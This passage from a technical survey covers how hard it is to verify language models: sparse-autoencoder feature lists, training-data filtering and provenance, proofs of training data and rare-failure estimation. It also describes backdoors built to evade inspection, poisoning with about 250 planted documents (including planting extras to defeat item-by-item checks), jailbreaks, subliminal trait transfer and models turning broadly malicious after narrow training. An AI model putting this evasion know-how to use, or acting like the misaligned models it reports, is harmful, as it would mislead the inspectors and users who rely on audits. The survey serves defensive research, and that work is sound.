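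This means that a buyer who doesn't trust the developer can't, in general, rely on a clean inspection to rule out planted behaviour. Some planted behaviour may still be detectable. The proof for inspectors with full access covers particular training methods for simple networks, and language models are trained with different methods. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also argues that an attacker who acts only through the labels of training examples can't use cryptography to stop someone from reconstructing the trigger from enough labelled examples. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will detect the planted behaviour in the first place.

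The theorem doesn't show that ordinarily trained models are impossible to inspect, because nobody is trying to hide anything in ordinary training. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC researchers discuss a related cryptographic result of their own and consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a precise disguise. They still treat hidden behaviour as a potential problem in practice, because most trained networks remain largely opaque. They suggest that an inspector who could also observe the training might detect what she can't find in the finished weights.

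## Can a model's internal features be listed and checked instead?

Unlike a single weight, a feature might be harmful or harmless. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed listing every feature in a network. With a complete list, a researcher could claim that no feature in the model has a given property, and could rule out certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a task. Researchers now call this plan enumerative safety. Part of its appeal is that it might reveal problems nobody had thought to test for.

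Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A chatbot that can summarise a murder mystery, for example, needs some way to represent poisoning and lying. Instead of claiming that the model has no feature for deception, they suggest a subtler claim, such as that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. To check this, an inspector would need a list of the features and a map of the connections between them.

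### Three features in two neurons

If every neuron represented one feature, a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features. But Elhage and colleagues say that such neurons seem rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Suppose the features are "French", "chemistry" and "poetry", and the network has two neurons, whose activations can be negative. We can draw each feature as an arrow whose coordinates are the two activations. The arrows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart.

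| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When the network reads an English chemistry textbook, its activations are −0.5 and 0.87. To compute which features are active, a later layer multiplies these activations by the numbers in each row and adds the results. This gives 1 for chemistry and −0.5 for each of the others. After ReLU, only the 1 for chemistry is left, so the layer recovers the features exactly.

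A French chemistry textbook activates two features, whose arrows add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The later layer gets 0.5 for French, 0.5 for chemistry and 0 for poetry, which are the right features at half their strength. For a French poem about chemistry, the three arrows cancel out and both activations are zero. No method can distinguish these activations from those of a text with none of the three features.

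Such interference does little harm if the features are rare. If two features are each active on one input in a thousand, independently of each other, then only one in a thousand of the inputs that activate the first also activates the second. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it stored only the two most important ones, but when they were rare, it stored more. Language models have many very rare features, such as those for minor public figures.

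An inspector who lists the two neurons in the example gets one that responds to all three features and another that responds to two. The list doesn't show that there are three features, or which of the infinitely many directions on the paper they correspond to.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that developers could train models without superposition, but expected this to make the models perform much worse for their size. Researchers could also look for the directions in an ordinary model after training, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

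### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on another model's activations. They run that model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as after the twelfth layer. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they typically use 500 million tokens.

The autoencoder turns each set of activations, h, into a much longer list of numbers, z:

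z = ReLU(Uh + b)

It then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

ĥ = Dz + c

Training sets the numbers in U, b, D and c. Each column of D is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, and each number in z is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, and the researchers choose its strength, λ. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values in z.

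The example with three features shows why the penalty is necessary. For a French text, the activations are 1 and 0, and an autoencoder with the right directions can rebuild them with z = (1, 0, 0). Because the three directions add up to zero, z = (2, 1, 1) gives the same activations, but it wrongly marks chemistry and poetry as present. The penalty is λ for the first answer and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

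Shi and colleagues call the numbers in z "latents" rather than "features" because researchers still have to show that a latent corresponds to one of the model's features. A dictionary is a collection of latents and their directions.

Researchers then give a language model passages that activate a latent and ask it to label the latent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents for GPT-2, an early language model, would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on which model writes the labels. Earlier methods cost about $200,000.

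### Is the list complete?

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, whereas CERN knew how many joints the LHC had. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary used to list them. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, has 34 million latents, of which about 12 million are ever active. "Gemma Scope", which presents an open set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, warns that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features, since many latents probably overlap.

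A dictionary's reconstruction error is one sign that it is incomplete. According to Shi and colleagues, the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the error of increasingly large dictionaries for a larger version of Gemma 2, and the curve levels off at about 19%. This is an extrapolation, and a different method might do better. But anyone proving something about the whole model would have to assume the worst about the unexplained part, as in the compact proofs for small transformers.

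A small part of the activations can have a large effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who divided a model's representation of a concept into a small part, with 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. When they swapped the small part for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary that explains most of the variation could therefore still miss a part that strongly affects behaviour, though the experiment didn't test whether sparse autoencoders do miss it.

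Larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues (2025) added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, choosing latents unlike any the smaller one already had. This reduced the smaller dictionary's error by about 10%.

Researchers can directly measure how many features a dictionary misses only if they already know which features the activations contain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of dictionaries with 3,200 latents on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Some features were far more common than others, as they probably are in language. Two types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them for the most common features. The best type found 43%. When all the features were equally common, one type found 99.9% and another almost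 none.

These percentages may not apply to real models, whose features are related in ways the artificial ones were not. The bias towards common features is still a concern, because a feature that matters for a rare failure is probably rare itself.

### Is there only one list?

Two inspectors who train dictionaries on the same model may get different lists of features. A common reason is splitting, in which one feature is spread over several latents. Makelov and colleagues (2025) made artificial data with only two features and found that a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. The wrong list can therefore score better on the training objective, even with unlimited data. In GPT-2, they found a single yes-or-no property of a sentence spread over at least ten latents.

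Absorption is more dangerous for an inspector. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for poison in general and another for ricin. A text about ricin should activate both, at a penalty of 2λ if each has a value of 1. But if the direction for ricin also includes the direction for poison, the ricin latent can reconstruct the same activations alone, at a penalty of about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours a poison latent that does not respond to ricin. An inspector who relies on the poison latent will miss ricin, even though all the texts that activate that latent are about poison.

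Researchers have observed absorption in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not respond to the word "short". In first-letter tests, average absorption rates reached about 35%. In another comparison, a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduced the rate from 49% to 5%. These tests cover only spelling.

Lists can also differ between training runs. Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries from different random starting points, and 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that do not reappear mostly have weak effects and respond to superficial details of the text. The differences between runs therefore matter less to a researcher who wants to know a model's main features than to an inspector looking for one rare feature.

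*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, says that no general theorem yet shows that the recovered features are a model's unique and complete set. It also says that the conditions under which a dictionary would be unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents, are an open question.

### Are the labels right?

Researchers often score a label by whether a language model can use it to predict when the latent will be active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary dictionaries with ones that had some of their numbers frozen at random values and only the rest trained. The partly random ones scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90, so a good score doesn't show that training found directions the model uses. Some other tests separate the two more clearly. For example, random directions did much worse when researchers tried to control one specific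 behaviour of GPT-2 by editing a few latents.

People can find patterns in random directions too. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in BERT, an earlier language model. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

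Even an accurate label describes only the texts that activate a latent. The inspector also needs to know how the latent affects the model's answers, which she can test by changing its value and observing what happens.

### Does a harmful answer need a harmful feature?

Even with a complete, correctly labeled list of features, an inspector can't rule out harmful answers by checking features one at a time if harmless features can combine to produce a harmful answer, as the two harmless weights did in the earlier example. A poison recipe might need only the features for chemistry, numbered instructions and being helpful, all of which a good chatbot has.

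Some evidence comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) examines the 25 latents most important to a jailbreak defence in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and reports that many were less active when the harmful request came inside a jailbreak. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request would activate, rather than by introducing new ones. If so, the harmful answer is caused by a missing signal, and an inspector looking for a harmful feature would find nothing. This evidence is tentative because it relies on labels that the researchers didn't trust enough to use for selecting latents.

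### Mapping the connections

To rule out harmful circuits, an inspector has to know how the features affect one another. She can calculate the connection between two features from the weights between them, but superposition distorts the result. Suppose the network with the French, chemistry and poetry features is only supposed to pass each feature on to the next layer. The connection from French to French is 1, as it should be. But the connection from French to chemistry, which should be 0, is −0.5 because their arrows are not at right angles, so French suppresses chemistry.

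Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such unwanted connections interference weights. They can't always be filtered out by size, because in a small language model the researchers had studied earlier, they overlapped in size with the useful connections for at least one feature. A more reliable test is to remove each connection and see whether the model gets worse. But a dictionary with 10 million features has up to 100 trillion connections to test, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers may eventually need billions of features.

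They write that interference weights may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole, though they ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence. They avoid the problem by mapping how features affect one another on a single prompt. Each map is valid only for that prompt, so an inspector who uses these maps is sampling again. Researchers who tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, judged that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts.

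Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably mostly ignore interference weights, but they are not convinced. Ignoring these weights would be risky for an inspector who wants to certify that a system lacks a failure mode. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. If so, an inspector who ignored them would miss some of the failures that an attacker looks for.

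#### Dividing up the weights

Some researchers now divide up a model's weights instead of its activations. They look for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Because the pieces add up to all the weights, they leave nothing out, which is an advantage over a dictionary of activations.

Shi and colleagues describe the most advanced attempt, in which Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) divided 28 million of a language model's roughly 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. When they repeated this with between half and four times as many pieces, the number the model used stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. In the dictionaries they used for comparison, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size, so dividing up the parameters seems less prone to splitting.

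Bushnaq and colleagues also wanted to be able to remove any combination of the pieces marked as unimportant for an input without changing the output much. This is close to what an inspector needs, because she could then ignore those pieces even if they could interact. But a short automated search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically, so the method did not fully achieve this goal.

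Olah and colleagues also question whether weights are always a sum of separate pieces. They imagine two features that a network has to double. If the features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, a single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4.

### What "Certified Circuits" certifies

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal guarantee about circuits, which in this paper consist of neurons or the connections between them. The method starts from a set of examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles. An existing algorithm selects the neurons that seem to matter for those photographs, but adding or removing a few photographs can change the selection.

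Anani and colleagues therefore run the algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the photographs. In their main image experiments, each photograph has a 60% chance of being left out of each subset. They certify a neuron as part of the circuit if the algorithm selects it reliably more than 95% of the time, and as outside the circuit if the algorithm leaves it out more than 95% of the time. They make no claim about the remaining neurons and drop them from the circuit.

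With these settings, the certificate guarantees at 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one photograph would not change a neuron's status. In other experiments with larger sets of examples, it covered up to 59 such edits.

The certified circuits were also about half the size of the ordinary ones, yet they recognised more test images of their concept when everything outside the circuit was switched off (95%, compared with 83%). The neurons the method removed often responded to things that merely appear alongside the concept, such as wrists in pictures of digital watches.

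But a certified circuit for poison recipes would not show that the model has no other way to produce them. A neuron certified as outside the circuit could still contribute to a recipe on a prompt unlike those in the set. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't be used to find a failure that nobody has seen. Anani and colleagues warn against reading certified explanations as complete accounts of a model's behaviour. They mention a different certificate, by Hadad and colleagues (2026), for whether a fixed circuit remains faithful to the network under small changes to the input, but so far it works only for small networks.

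### Can an incomplete list still find failures?

Critics of enumeration argue that it ignores how features combine, and that today's dictionaries are neither complete nor unique. They can also point to comparisons such as Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which, according to Shi and colleagues, found that detectors built on sparse autoencoder dictionaries did worse on average than standard ones, even when training data were scarce or badly labelled.

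Defenders reply that a list can be useful without being complete. A standard detector needs someone to name the property and collect examples of it, whereas a dictionary may reveal a property that nobody had thought of. If the dictionary contains a latent that seems to represent a hidden goal, an inspector can check by running the model on suitable prompts. The inspector can do this even if the dictionary lacks most of the model's other features, or if another training run would have produced a different list.

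*AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, uses dictionaries in this way. An AI agent acts as the inspector, and one of its tools runs a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 50 prompts. At each token, the tool keeps the 50 most active latents in one layer. A language model then discards latents whose labels concern low-level details or grammar, and the tool drops every position where the active latents don't form a coherent group.

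These choices make sense for a search, because the agent can't read millions of labels and most of them are irrelevant. But when the goal is to certify that a failure is absent, each choice could cause the agent to miss it. The harmful feature might be active only on a 51st prompt, be the 51st most active latent, belong to another layer, or be mislabeled as a grammar feature.

Researchers know which behaviours are hidden in the test models, so they can measure how often an inspector fails to find them. This miss rate applies only to behaviours like the ones in the test. A search through features could still be unable to detect failures that nobody thought to include, as CERN's cold measurements were unable to detect gaps in the copper.

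## Can training data be checked item by item?

A developer has a list of the texts and images she trained a model on, because she collected them, but nobody has a complete list of the model's features. For each training item, she can ask whether it matches something already known to be harmful, whether it looks harmful, and how it affects the trained model. Computers can search trillions of words for known harmful items. Judging unfamiliar items is less reliable, and finding out how an item affects the model is harder still.

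### Searching for known items

A developer may want to know whether a certain password appears in her training data. Reading all the data for each search would be slow, so she builds an index once and searches that instead. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index based on a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

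Reading the text "banana" to its end from each of its six letters gives six entries, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Entries that begin with the same string are next to each other. The string "ana" begins the second and third entries, so it occurs twice in the text. To find these entries, the computer looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain them, and repeats. A list of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 such steps.

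Liu and colleagues built an index of that size in about two days on a single machine. The index can count the occurrences of a string of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. If the count is zero, the string is not in the dataset. Exhaustive verification over trillions of positions is feasible here because the check only compares strings.

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) search a model's training data for passages that appear word for word in its answer. For OLMo 2 32B, one of their models, the search covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. When a model correctly solved a math competition problem, the search found one step of its calculation verbatim in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

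Exact search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many unrelated programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. The search did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but poorly on snippets of more than 15. A developer who searches for a poison recipe and finds nothing has shown only that this wording of the recipe is absent.

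#### Known images in LAION-5B

Even resizing an image changes the file and therefore its cryptographic hash. Investigators instead compute perceptual hashes from how a picture looks, so a slightly altered copy usually gets the same or a similar hash. One such system, PhotoDNA, stores hashes of known images of child sexual abuse. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, most US institutions may not legally view these images, so researchers rely on hashes to find them.

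In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method on LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the Observatory found more than 1,000 abuse images. The Observatory evaluated only a subset of the files, so there were probably thousands more.

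According to 404 Media, LAION-5B consists of more than five billion links to images, not the images themselves. An inspector therefore can't check an image that has gone offline, although a model may have learned from it earlier. Fortune (2023) describes cleaning up the data afterwards as difficult. The Observatory asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned.

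Checking every image in a dataset against the hash database still misses nearly all abuse images that nobody has reported yet, because the database has no hashes for them.

### Filtering items that look harmful

A developer can use a classifier, a program that scores each text for signs of harm, to find harmful texts that nobody has catalogued. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing such texts keeps a model from learning dangerous biology. They measured knowledge about biological weapons indirectly, using a public set of related but fairly harmless questions.

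Their filter has two stages. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on relevant topics, and kept 6,178 of the terms as a blocklist. A document with fewer than two of these terms passes. The remaining documents go to a small language model, which the researchers trained to distinguish the relevant papers from ordinary biology. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

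In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more blocked terms. This removed 8.4% of the main dataset, or about 35 million of its 410 million documents. On a labelled test set, the blocklist missed about 2% of the relevant documents. More than half of the test documents it flagged were harmless, but a developer with plenty of text can do without some harmless documents.

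The true miss rate may be higher. Most of the relevant documents in the test set were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on such data may struggle with other kinds of text.

One study trained and compared several models with 6.9 billion parameters. When a model could see four possible answers to a question, strict filtering of the training data reduced its accuracy from 43% to 35%. When it had to rate each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the same as guessing. General knowledge hardly changed.

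The filtered models also resisted tampering meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with other safeguards. This suggests that the knowledge was missing rather than suppressed. But the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt contained a text with the answer, so evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge doesn't carry over to a system that can search the web.

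Filtering seems less useful against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams who filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, which sometimes made their models easier to attack. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model can become rude or too compliant without learning any particular fact. If so, developers may not be able to prevent such behaviour by removing a small set of documents.

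Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In tests on medical knowledge, this suppressed as much unwanted knowledge as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the same amount of medicine. It could also tolerate labelling errors given enough training computation, so a filter may prevent a failure even if it misses some of the relevant items.

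#### 250 harmful documents in a billion

A dataset of a billion documents might contain 250 harmful ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports joint work with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents could plant hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

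If the developer runs every document through a classifier with a 1% miss rate and deletes whatever it flags, an average of 2.5 of the 250 harmful documents will remain (250 × 0.01). The chance that none remain is 0.99^250, or about 8%.

She could instead read a random 1% of the documents. At one minute per document, reading these 10 million documents would take about 80 working years. By the same arithmetic, the sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one harmful document, though she would have to recognise it as harmful. Even if she recognised and deleted every harmful document in the sample, about 247 would remain in the dataset. The sample is mainly useful as a warning, since she could then search the whole dataset for documents like the one she found.

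The average of 2.5 assumes that the classifier's miss rate applies to these documents. If an attacker wrote all 250 in a style that the classifier doesn't recognise, they may all get through. But if the classifier catches all but two or three, those may be too few to have any effect. A filter can therefore prevent a failure without finding every harmful document, provided that the failure requires many of them.

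### What does an item do to the model?

A document may look harmless and still make the model worse. A developer can define its effect as the difference in behavior between a model trained on all the data and one trained on everything except that document. If the first model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time and the second 2% of the time, the document's effect is three percentage points.

Measuring each document's effect directly would take too long. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 graphics processors. Repeating it once for each of the 410 million documents would take about 5.6 million years on the same machines. The developer would also need several runs per document to separate its effect from chance, because random factors such as document order usually make two runs on identical data produce slightly different models.

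Influence functions estimate how removing a training item would change a model, without retraining it. For example, a model might have a single weight, w, and be trained on the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4. The loss for each number x is (w − x)²/2. Training minimizes the average loss by setting w to the average of the numbers, which is 1. Without the 4, the best w would be 0.

An influence function estimates this change from the model that has already been trained:

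change in w ≈ (1/n) × (slope of the item's loss) / (curvature of the average loss)

The slope measures how hard the item pulls on the weight, and the curvature measures how firmly the full dataset holds the weight in place. Here n is 4, the slope at w = 1 is 1 − 4 = −3, and the curvature is 1. The formula estimates a change of −0.75, which gives a new weight of 0.25, but the actual new weight is 0. In this example the error shrinks as the number of items grows.

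In a model with a billion weights, the slope is a list of a billion numbers and the curvature is a table with a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate further. The OLMoTrace paper calls influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens, so Liu and colleagues searched for matching text instead.

Attribution estimates are also hard to check. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts it can state only afterwards. A good attribution method should then find the abstracts that express each fact. But an abstract can express a fact without being necessary for the model to learn it, because the model may have learned the same fact from another abstract.

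#### Effects that don't add up

Two documents may contain the same poison recipe, and either may be enough to teach it to the model. A test that removes one document at a time will then find that neither has an effect, even though removing both would keep the model from learning the recipe. The same problem arose when an inspector removed weights one at a time.

The effects of removing documents one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. If a model can answer a dangerous question only by combining two documents, removing either one makes it fail. Testing each document separately therefore attributes the whole answer to each, and the two effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

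An attacker can defeat item-by-item checks by planting more documents than he needs. If 250 documents are enough to plant a behaviour and he plants 300, removing any one of them leaves the behaviour in place. A developer who perfectly measured the effect of removing each document would therefore clear all 300.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

Sometimes a careful reader would find nothing wrong with any item. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered what they call subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student developed a preference for owls too.

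In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers filter the training data to make sure that it doesn't mention the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran their version of the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and discarded any output that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. Some student models still answered a question about their favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

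Training on any list of numbers might change a model's tastes. To check this, Blank and colleagues trained another student on numbers that the same model had written without being told to love anything. This student's activations hardly moved in the direction associated with the trait, while those of the ordinary students moved steadily in that direction.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student start out as the same model. Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors, fixed amounts added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Telling the teacher to love cats does nearly the same thing as adding such a vector. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar vector, which gives it the love of cats too. When the researchers removed the vector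 from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

Another model represents cats in a different direction, so its own cat vector doesn't help it predict the teacher's numbers. Blank and colleagues confirmed this with two open models, Qwen and OLMo. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had generated.

The same file of numbers can therefore change one model and leave another unaffected. A developer can't determine whether the file is safe to train on by inspecting only its contents. She also has to know which model generated it, what traits that model had, and which model she is about to train.

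Later work has limited the finding. Nief and colleagues observed subliminal learning only when they used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA-style training. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same instruction as in training, but in only 13% with no instruction. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

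Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. That seems fair for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models.

Two papers from October 2026 extend the finding. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed on traits through scores instead of text, by having a judge model with the trait grade the student's answers. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference between the judges' scores, and it occurred for only some pairs of traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favourite colour sometimes makes a student favour a different colour more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a model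 only for the teacher's known traits could therefore miss what the model learned.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Items with an obvious flaw can also have effects that a reader would not expect. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so similar code had very different effects depending on the request that came with it. A filter for texts that encourage violence or deceit would have been unlikely to remove the code in either case.

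Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misbehaviour as broad but uneven, affecting some questions more than others. They tried different training schedules but found none that clearly avoided the broader damage while teaching the narrow task equally well. However, a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer each one afterwards. An inspector could use these predictions to choose which questions to examine, but would still have to test the trained model.

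### Are these all the data?

A developer knows what data she used, but a buyer or regulator sees only what she shows them. Checking every item on a list proves little if the list is incomplete, as with the LHC's joints.

Developers publish few details about how they filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies reported filtering their data for harmful content, but that none explained precisely what they had removed or how well the filter worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data only in general terms, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to the future. According to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), developers could in theory provide verifiable evidence about their data, but usually make general claims that nobody can check.

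Showing that a model learned from certain data is easier than showing that it learned from nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who trains a model on private data before training it on the data she has declared. To rule this out, the paper proposes proof of learning. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and records which data she used between checkpoints. A verifier can then start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

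Checking every step this way amounts to training the whole model again. If the verifier checks only some of the steps, she is sampling. With 1,000 steps and undeclared data in just one of them, checking 50 steps at random gives her a 5% chance of catching it. Developers may also refuse, for commercial reasons, to hand over their checkpoints.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for more efficient methods in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a proof of training data as any protocol by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, so that she can't choose a convenient one later.

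Another method relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting data it has just seen. A verifier can look for this improvement at a checkpoint to find out whether the developer trained on a particular item. The methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on proof of learning.

This is good evidence that the developer hasn't lied about a large part of the training data, but weaker evidence that no documents were hidden. The verifier needs a copy of an item to test whether it was used, and has no copy of what the developer hid. Retraining from a checkpoint also rarely reproduces the next one exactly, because of rounding errors, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Adding 250 documents may change the weights by no more than that.

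## Can a rare failure be estimated before it appears in a sample?

A developer who can't check all of a model's inputs, weights, features or training data can still test the model at random. But if 3 million tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a million, even if the true rate is far lower. Several methods try to estimate lower rates with far fewer tests. Each relies on an assumption in place of the missing tests, for example about where the failures are or how risk varies between questions, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

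### Drawing failures more often than they occur

In importance sampling, a tester draws questions from a pool in which failures are more common than in ordinary use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of question x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in her pool. If she draws n questions from her pool, her estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the questions that fail)

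Suppose one question in a million is about a certain poison, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to a fifth of these and to no others. Its true failure rate is then one in 5 million. A tester who suspects this makes half of her 1,000 questions about the poison, and the chatbot fails on about 100 of them. Poison questions are 500,000 times as common in her test as in ordinary use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500,000. She adds up the weights and divides by 1,000, which gives an estimate of about one in 5 million. Plain sampling would need about 500 million questions to produce 100 failures.

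The method gives the right rate on average over many tests, as long as every failing question has some chance of appearing, but the tester runs only one test, and its result can be far off. Suppose the chatbot also fails on one in 100,000 of the other questions because of some odd phrase. The true rate is then about one in 100,000. The test includes only 500 ordinary questions, so there is a 99.5% chance that none of them fails and the tester again reports one in 5 million, about 50 times too low. If one does fail, it gets a weight of about 2, and she reports about one in 500, roughly 200 times too high.

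Importance sampling therefore works well only if the tester has a good idea of where the failures are and knows how common her test questions are in ordinary use.

### A benchmark with known probabilities

Researchers can check the accuracy of such estimates only on rare events whose true probability they know. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They treated a model as failing when its top choice for the next token was a particular target token. The inputs were random strings in eight styles, such as hexadecimal characters or English words.

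For each model and input style, the researchers ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token ranked first. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One chooses each input token separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other starts from an input and changes one token at a time, in a random walk that favours high scores, so it can also find combinations of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end of the input.

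Both methods have to find an input that produces the target, which can be as hard as finding a jailbreak. Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that don't need such an input. The simpler one measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would close. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each set of activations just before the output into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, enough to include some one-in-a-billion events. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but the split only makes them uncorrelated.

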